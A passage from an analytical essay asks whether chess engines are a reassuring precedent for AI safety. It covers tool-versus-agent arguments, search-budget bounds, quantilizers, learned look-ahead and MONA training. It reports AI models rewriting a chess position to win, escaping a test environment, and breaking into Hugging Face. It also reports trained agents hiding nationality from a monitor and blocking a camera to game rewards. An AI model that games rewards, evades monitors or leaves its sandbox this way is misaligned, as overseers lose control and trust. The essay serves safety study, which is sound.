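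That reader also described a way for the guardrails to fail. Suppose an AI looks for the program that will answer a question fastest. One candidate happens to send current through the computer in a pattern that emits radio signals, which it uses to reach a nearby wireless router, steal money online, and have faster hardware delivered and plugged in. If the AI can predict all this and picks programs by how soon the answer will arrive, it will pick that one. The reader suggested instead scoring programs with a fixed formula that estimates their speed, as theorists do when they count the steps of an algorithm, so that the answer's actual arrival time would not affect the score.

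The radio scenario is far-fetched, but the difference between a calculated score and a measured one is real. AlphaZero computes its results from the rules. The noughts-and-crosses program won games that ran on actual machines, and it found a physical effect that its makers had not intended. Skalse replied to his critic that people should examine how leaky the distinction is in each case. It leaks very little for a chess engine, but much more for a language-model agent that works through a shell, because shell commands are meant to change the computer.

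#### What training can change

Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Skalse on a paper about optimizers that arise during training, granted that a solver will generally not rewrite itself into something that acts on the world. But a training procedure can make that change, and he thought it very likely that in many cases a system would be a solver early in training and act on the world later. He also thought that a solver could cause trouble even without that change. Every search has an objective, and if training instils the wrong one, the system may remain capable in new situations while pursuing something its makers did not want.

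AlphaZero's training produced no such change beyond the board, presumably because it could not reward one. Hubinger's point therefore depends on what the training rewards. A general model trained to finish tasks on real computers is rewarded for changing files, sending requests and getting around obstacles. The habits that make it useful are of Skalse's second kind, although training can also discourage particular methods.

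Hubinger prefers to define an agent by its mechanism, as an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. Under that definition, Stockfish has always been an agent. The definition fits the evidence from chess, where the engines' search over their own actions was harmless because those actions were chess moves.

### Narrow goals and broad ones

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that AlphaZero could never become a general agent through its own efforts. They use a standard philosophical account of action, in which beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. A desire here is a tendency to do whatever the agent believes will bring about an outcome, not a feeling. Improving an agent's beliefs does not give it new desires.

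Jebari and Lundborg call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces in a winning position can produce only further desires about the board, such as a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3. They distinguish this from a desire to win chess matches. A program that wanted to win matches, and knew enough about the world, would try to persuade people to play against it.

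The argument then takes three steps:

1. An agent can get new beliefs from the world, but it can derive new desires only from desires it already has.
2. A derived desire is never more productive than the one it came from. The wish to move a pawn cannot give rise to the wish to win.
3. So an agent with only narrow desires will stay narrow, however much its intelligence improves.

The argument also holds outside closed domains. A thermostat acts on a real room, but it will never close the blinds, because its only instruction is to switch on the cooling when its thermometer passes a certain reading. Jebari and Lundborg discuss an automatic lawnmower that might learn that sticks jam its blades and decide to remove the tree that drops them. They argue that people read such broad aims into machines whose real instructions are much narrower. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may wander at random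 and turn when it bumps into something, without aiming to clean the room.

This case shows that a narrow enough rule can keep even a machine in the physical world to its task. MuZero's work on YouTube was similar.

#### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo thinks it is wrong to say that desires can come only from earlier desires, which would make it hard to see how a machine gets its first one. He says an agent can gain a desire by working out that something would serve a goal it already has, or because something modifies the agent itself. A program that learns the video game StarCraft starts with random settings and no desires. By the end of training it wants to win, in whatever sense a program can, because an optimiser has repeatedly adjusted its settings.

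Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influence from a programmer or from natural selection, but they set aside natural selection as very slow unless researchers guide it. Ngo replies that the boundary of the agent is arbitrary. Training is an outside influence if the agent is only the network that picks actions, but an internal one if the agent includes the training procedure. Either way, a system that starts without general agency might develop it if its training environment is complex enough.

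He also objects to calling AlphaZero superintelligent just because it achieves its narrow goal better than any human would. By that standard, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. This objection and his view that thermostats have no desires at all are mostly disputes about words, and they matter much less than the point about training.

Jebari and Lundborg are right about a finished AlphaZero, for much the same reason as Rischel, but their conclusion is narrower than their paper's title might suggest. They rule out *spontaneous* emergence, in which a narrow agent becomes general by improving itself, but don't claim to rule out *accidental* emergence, in which developers build a general agent and mistake it for a narrow one. Their example is a machine told to make pig iron from iron ore. It seems specialised only because it knows so little, and that changes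 when it learns that there is ore under people's towns. They think developers are unlikely to make this mistake but leave the full argument to others. One critic objected that the exception makes their argument circular, since nobody can tell in advance which systems are like AlphaZero and which are like the iron maker.

Language models are hard to place in this scheme. Developers train them mainly to predict text, which seems a narrow aim, but much of that text records people pursuing all kinds of goals. When o1-preview was told to win at chess, it behaved more like the hypothetical program that wants to win matches than like AlphaZero. The instruction was productive in Jebari and Lundborg's terms, because together with what the model had learned about files, it led to the aim of editing one. The model's training had been broad from the beginning, so no narrow agent had to become general.

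### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a task. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general intelligence could do. An agent that acts in the world would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on it. Under this proposal, general systems would not need to be as ignorant as chess engines.

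He makes two claims that bear directly on the precedent: that developers can bound a system's task without bounding its knowledge of the world, and that restricting resources and information at a system's boundaries limits what it can do. His main example is translation. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French, a translator has to know that "it" is the trophy, because the French words for trophy and suitcase take different pronouns. Knowing about luggage improves the translation without giving the translator a reason to do anything besides translate.

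Drexler therefore disagrees with the reader who thought the danger lay in the world model. The *CheatBench* results give him some support. AI models with similar knowledge of computers behaved very differently, so something other than knowledge must determine whether a model leaves its task.

Drexler relies largely on boundaries to keep AI systems within their tasks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had an assigned task, but their isolation from one another failed. This is only partly a fair test of his proposal, because a working boundary might have been enough. Still, people who rely on bounded services need the bounds to hold against a capable system that is looking for gaps, and Stockfish has never tested its own limits in that way.

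Drexler does not claim that his scheme is inherently safe. His report lists many risks, including that people could use AI services to develop dangerous agents, and it calls for more study of how to avoid unintended agent-like behaviour. It also describes the services model as partly a recommendation, and a recommendation protects people only if developers follow it. A forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes a later disclaimer in which Drexler wrote that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". The commenter thinks people could probably turn the components of even a well-behaved system into a misaligned agent fairly easily, but does not count this against research on tools because the danger exists whatever approach one takes.

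### Where an algorithm ends

The essayist Gwern doubts that the bounds will last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a program can achieve more as it models and controls more of them. Google Maps and Waze only list routes, but if enough drivers follow the advice, it changes the traffic and can slow everyone down, even when each route is the best one for its driver.

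A tool can have large effects even if its outputs aren't selected to produce them. A program that scores a route for one car is not world-directed, even if its advice jams a whole neighbourhood. It would become world-directed if it scored its advice by predicting how all the drivers would react. Gwern expects designers to keep making such changes because they improve results.

Stockfish's search covers chess positions and moves, but not the engine's memory, the processor, the clock, the opponent or the tournament organisers. People set that limit and have had little reason to change it, since tournaments reward only legal moves and developers could always find more strength inside the game. A similar limit would restrict an agent more in other work. For example, an agent that is not allowed to affect anyone cannot buy a bicycle, because the purchase affects the seller.

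Gwern's central argument has a simple mathematical core. An agent with extra actions can always decline to use them, so with enough experience to learn when they help, it should do at least as well as a tool without them. If $A$ is the original action set, $W$ the extra actions and $Q(a)$ the expected score from action $a$, then

$$\max_{a \in A \cup W} Q(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} Q(a).$$

This holds whatever the score measures. When o1-preview won by rewriting the position, the extra commands raised its recorded result, as the inequality allows, but did not make it any better at chess. Because extra actions can raise the score, developers will want to give models more of them, but models can also use them to raise the score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task.

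The 2014 forum post *Tools want to become agents* applies similar reasoning to a program that only makes plans. The best plan uses the owner's resources as efficiently as possible, and the AI is one of those resources, so a good plan may give the AI a larger role. A chess engine has no comparable option in any position.

Gwern also expects people to stop supervising. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the time needed for each decision, and the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

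$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}.$$

With $h = 0.5$, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to remove the person.

In "advanced chess", a person and an engine play as a team. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, weaker players were leaving most of the play to engines and choosing among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and people now mainly prepare the openings. Requiring a human to approve each move became a handicap within about a decade. Nobody came to harm, because the engines' safety had never depended on that approval.

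### Choosing what to compare

All these arguments start from a comparison, and Yudkowsky distrusted how people choose their comparisons. Karnofsky had claimed that nearly all software works as a tool that gives advice. In the *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky pointed to software that people seldom notice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move their arms and trading programs place orders, all without showing anyone a list of options. Programs that give advice come to mind easily because they are designed to display things to people.

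In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky called the wider problem "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other with a class of past cases that supports its own conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it to technologies that improve exponentially. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons were weakest when the new thing differs from the old cases more than the old cases differ from one another, and when people use the comparisons to shut down discussion. He preferred to examine how a specific design would work.

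The argument from chess engines can be criticized for its choice of examples. Deep Blue, Stockfish and AlphaZero resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a language model with shell access. Someone who used trading programs as the example instead, which act on the world faster than people can follow, would reach a less comforting conclusion.

Karnofsky replied that he and Yudkowsky differed over how useful such comparisons are. Another reader thought that Yudkowsky's rule was itself a tactic in the argument, since it lets a person dismiss whatever similar things have done in the past. This objection has some merit, because it would be foolish to ignore a record of decades. But we can explain the engines' good record by how they work, and those reasons may not apply to a general model.

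The same criticism could apply to the later cases. The break-in at Hugging Face made the news because it was alarming, and researchers gave language models a shell partly to see whether they would misuse it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues from striking incidents. In one, o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In another, an OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

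One incident like these is enough to refute the claim that AI systems never leave their tasks, but no collection of anecdotes can show how often they do. *CheatBench* is better evidence on frequency because it reports every model's rate, including the zeros, although its researchers planted the opportunities to cheat. The models it tests are also current systems of the kind in question, so evidence from them relies much less on analogy than evidence from Stockfish does.

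A better reply for a defender of the precedent is that the argument from chess engines is about systems that pair a value function with a limited search. So far, the general-domain systems with recorded misbehaviour are not known to have that design. The web agents do have it, but there is no published record of how they behave outside their tasks.

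## What a search budget guarantees in a general model

A short calculation gives the most that a search budget could guarantee when a general model proposes the actions.

### The best case

Suppose that a general model serves as an agent's policy, and that each action it proposes has a probability $p$ of being harmful. For every decision, the search draws $n$ independent proposals, scores them and performs one. Assume the worst about the value function, namely that it picks a harmful action whenever one is on offer. The agent can still do harm only if at least one of the $n$ proposals is harmful, so

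$$P(\text{harmful choice}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

Over $T$ decisions, the probability of at least one harmful choice is at most $Tnp$. With one harmful proposal in a million, 64 proposals per decision and 500 decisions, that is

$$500 \times 64 \times 0.000001 = 0.032,$$

or about 3 per cent. The value function has dropped out of the calculation, so the guarantee would survive errors as bad as KataGo's about rings of stones.

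If $p$ is 0.0001 instead, the bound is 3.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. With the same search budget, the exact formula for independent proposals allows a risk of 96 per cent. A budget limits how much the search can multiply the policy's risk, so it guarantees little unless the policy is already very safe.

Showing that $p$ is so small is also hard. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one proposal in a million is harmful, testers would need to check about three million proposals and find no harmful ones, and they would have to recognise harm when they saw it. They would also need to test the model in the kinds of situation where people will use it. A web page written by a dishonest seller, for example, could raise $p$ for every proposal the model makes on that page.

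### Why tree search is harder to bound

The bound $np$ holds even without independence, as long as each proposal has at most a probability $p$ of being harmful in the situation where the model makes it, whatever the search has already found. Independent proposals from one ordinary situation meet this condition, but a tree search may not, because its scores determine where it draws the next proposals. If a strange page scores well, the search draws more proposals from that page, where the model may be much more likely to propose something harmful than on the pages where testers measured $p$.

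A tree search can also assemble a harmful plan from steps that look harmless. Suppose a plan has three steps, and the model proposes each with a probability of 0.05. The probability of sampling the whole plan is $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, so 155 independent samples would include it about 2 per cent of the time. A tree search that keeps the five most likely actions at every step can cover every three-step plan made from those actions by examining $5 + 25 + 125 = 155$ situations. If each step of the harmful plan is the fifth most likely action, the search will reach it.

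The bound counts every harmful proposal as if the agent had performed it. This is less pessimistic than it looks for agents that search by acting, such as the web agent that Koh and colleagues built, because they perform the actions they consider.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor developed a related guarantee at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. If crashing the market is the most profitable option, a program that maximises profit will choose it.

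Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks those actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best tenth. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

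$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If one human trade in a million would crash the market, a 0.01-quantilizer would make such a trade at most once in 10,000 trades. The guarantee covers the size of the harm as well as its probability, and nobody has to specify the harm in advance.

Picking the best of $n$ independent proposals gives a similar guarantee, since it makes no action more than $n$ times as likely as under the policy, so $n$ takes the place of $1/q$. A comment on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* describes this as a simpler method that is almost as good. With 64 proposals, the chosen action ranks on average at about the 98.5th percentile of the policy's actions, compared with the 99.2nd for a quantilizer with the same cap ($q = 1/64$). The forum post *when to use quantilization* goes through Taylor's proof that no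 method gets a higher expected utility than a quantilizer under such a cap.

Quantilizers are also vulnerable to harmful sequences of steps that each look harmless. If an agent quantilizes three decisions separately with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of three actions can become $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ times as likely as in the base distribution.

The method also works best on tasks that people already do fairly well, such as translation, which is Drexler's example of a bounded service. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of around one in a billion to choose it reliably. The cap on expected harm is then around a billion times the expected harm of a randomly chosen human plan, which is too high to protect anyone.

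*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a quantilizing agent in a world where some states report the wrong reward. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, then picks a random state whose reported reward exceeds a threshold and stays there. Its average loss is close to zero when only a small fraction of the states are corrupt, so this guarantee too depends on bad options being rare at the start. Because the agent visits every state before choosing one, it would already have done any damage that a visit can do.

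### When the policy learns from the search

A developer might measure a small $p$ and then raise it with further training. Training a policy on its own search results, as AlphaZero does, raises the probability of whatever the search favours. Suppose a harmful action starts at one proposal in a million and always scores highest. In each round, the search picks the best of 64 proposals, and the policy then learns to match the search's choices exactly.

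| Rounds of training | Probability that the policy proposes the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.000064 |
| 2 | 0.0041 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 4 | more than 0.9999 |

The budget stays at 64 throughout. In the first round, the search picks the harmful action only about once in 16,000 decisions, but a long training run would contain many such examples. Real training would not copy the search so exactly and might take many more rounds.

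The same loop can make a policy safer. If the value function always gives the harmful action the lowest score, the search almost never picks it, and training makes it even rarer. The bound for a fixed policy holds for any value function, but once the policy learns from the search, the result depends largely on the value function.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed keeping AlphaGo Zero's training loop but replacing its tree search with other ways of getting better decisions out of a weak policy, which he called *capability amplification*. A question-answering system, for example, could break a question into parts, answer each part, and learn to produce the combined answer directly.

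On his account, the loop preserves good behaviour if the first policy is close enough to being aligned and each round of amplification improves the policy without making it less aligned. He thought letting a policy "think longer" might meet the second condition, but he did not think tree search would if it was aimed at a simple real-world goal.

Christiano didn't spell out his reason. A reader who asked about it was told that tree search maximises a given utility function, and that strongly optimising an imperfect one leads away from what people want. This seems right, and it explains why AlphaGo Zero had no such problem, since the rules of Go define the goal perfectly. Go also provides a check that is missing when a system only consults copies of itself. As another reader pointed out, even a badly played game ends with a real winner, which stops the policy from drifting away from reality.

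Training the policy to imitate the amplified decisions can also go wrong. One reader thought making this step safe was the hardest part of Christiano's proposal, because an arbitrary learning procedure might produce a policy that matches the good decisions in training but behaves differently elsewhere. The same reader expected systems restricted to safe learning methods to perform much worse than unrestricted ones.

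### Look-ahead without explicit search

Counting proposals can also understate how much planning goes into a decision. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, describes a network trained to play chess without tree search. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, which produced 15.3 billion scores. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these scores. To play, it scores each legal move once, about 30 in a typical position, and chooses the best.

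The table compares it with other programs. These Elo ratings come from games among the programs and are not on the human scale.

| Program | Search for each decision | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
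| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games while bots play on, and that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

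Memorisation cannot explain the puzzle results, because fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But the network did rely on search. It learned to approximate scores that Stockfish had produced with the equivalent of 8,864 days of searching, and a limit on search at the moment of decision does not apply to that earlier work. Explicit search still helps, as the gaps of more than 500 Elo points for AlphaZero and Leela show, so limiting it weakens these programs.

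#### Future moves inside a chess network

Good judgement without search could come from many rules of thumb or from look-ahead inside the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and handles each square separately. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. They counted each side's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

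Their main method, *activation patching*, works in three steps:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the probability it gives the correct move.
2. Change the position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that alters the best move, and run the network again.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the network's internal numbers for one square in one layer with those from the second run.

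If the probability of the correct move drops sharply, the network was using information stored on that square. In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from that square, the square where the first move lands and the square the researchers had altered, the most important square in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

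Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. The puzzles came from positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, so these results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

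*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to the fifth and seventh moves. The signal for the seventh was weak, and all the effects varied a lot with the type of position. In a set of 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares used by one line often made the network switch to the other. Comparing alternatives like this is part of tree search.

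#### Look-ahead that the output does not follow

A network can also find a good move internally and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move Leela's policy network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the solution but the final output did not, even though look-ahead was working normally. The last layers increasingly favoured safe, quiet moves, while 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's internal numbers away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

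This is partly encouraging, because it means a trained preference for caution can override what internal look-ahead has found. But it also makes $p$ harder to interpret. Testers who saw only the outputs would have concluded that the network could not solve these puzzles, yet a fairly small intervention recovered most of the solutions. Similarly, a general model that never proposes a harmful plan in testing may still be able to work one out.

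#### Planning in language models

There is less evidence from language models, and it concerns much smaller plans. For example, a model writing a rhyming couplet may choose the rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) credits Lindsey and colleagues with first locating a planning circuit in a pretrained language model, in 2025, and reports a replication on open models.

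*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger Qwen-3 models planned more than smaller ones, but used separate mechanisms for different tasks. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer struggled with complex planning tasks. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information about a plan that researchers can read from a model's internal numbers and information that the model uses. The second kind appeared only at particular scales and in particular architectures.

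Choosing a rhyme early is much simpler than planning to acquire computers, and none of this shows that a language model makes elaborate plans within one step. But a limit of 64 proposals restricts only how many times the agent calls the model, not how much the model works out each time, which seems to increase with the model's size. Reasoning models can also compare many options in writing before they propose anything, so a budget would have to count that text too.

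### Optimising a learned score too hard

A small search budget gives more definite protection against errors in a learned score. Language models often have a *reward model*, which learns to predict how people would rate an answer. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. More answers help at first, but they also give the reward model more chances to pick an answer it overrates.

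A toy example produces the whole pattern. Let 999 answers in every thousand be ordinary, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the reward model score them correctly. The remaining answer has a true value of −1 but gets the highest score of all. With $r = 0.001$, the average true value of the chosen answer is

$$(1-r)^n\,\frac{n}{n+1} - \left[1-(1-r)^n\right].$$

| Answers to choose from | Average true value of the chosen answer |
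|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | −0.26 |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table, so anyone who watched only the score would keep increasing $n$.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models, using a large reward model in place of human judges. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a later proof that best-of-n sampling shows the same effect when $n$ is large. The paper works with a softer version of best-of-n sampling, which lets developers choose a point between ordinary sampling and always taking the highest score.

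Developers may not have to keep $n$ small. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for ordinary best-of-n sampling, then corrects the scores using pessimism, the principle of treating uncertain estimates as low. This is meant to help because a reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. With the correction, results kept improving as $n$ grew. But the correction depends on recognising unfamiliar answers, so an answer that looks ordinary but gets too high a score from the reward model could still be chosen.

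KataGo's search could sometimes reach a capture, and applying the rules of Go there corrected the value function's mistake. Best-of-n sampling has no comparable correction, because it selects an output by the reward model's score and doesn't check that score against anything else.

### Short horizons in training

Developers can also limit how far ahead rewards count during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow from it, so an agent can learn to take an early step only because it makes a later measurement come out well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking* and propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent it.

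Ordinary training, with $r_i$ for the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ for the discount on later rewards, favours actions that increase

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds an overseer's approval:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

The overseer sets the approval $r^A_i$ by estimating how useful the action will be later, without seeing its consequences. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer. By contrast, AlphaZero's training labels every position with the final result of the game.

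#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but nothing measured whether the tests were thorough. Across ten training runs, ordinary training produced simple tests that poor code could pass. Models trained with MONA earned less reward, but their code did better on high-quality tests they never saw. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer to leave training room for improvement, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

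In the second, a model rewrote a loan application, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The model given ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

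It is less clear that the monitor caused the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still used the coded tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

The third environment was a grid on which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Each block earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. As a hypothetical example, an agent that delivers one block in 10 steps scores 0.90. If it first pushes the other block in front of the camera and then delivers both, taking 25 steps in total, it scores 1.75. In the experiments, agents trained with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera, and agents trained with MONA did not. Among the intermediate horizons tested, longer ones made obstruction more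 common but improved performance when the approval was unreliable.

#### What MONA leaves open

The approval must not depend on what actually happened. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a separate, frozen model in the loan task, the agent learned to signal nationality to that model instead. Their method also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also learn to mislead the overseer about a single action.

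A search budget restricts how many proposals the search can choose from but leaves $p$ unchanged. MONA removes one pressure that raises $p$ in training, but it does not limit proposals that come from the model's earlier training. A developer could use both, although each reduces performance.

In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably never have learned it, since no human overseer would have approved it. In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a strange move that won was a good move. When people can only estimate success, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may merely fool the scorer. MONA gives up the brilliant plans that nobody understands in order to avoid the ones that fool the scorer.

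For that reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of January 2025. They thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which makes this reason for waiting much weaker.
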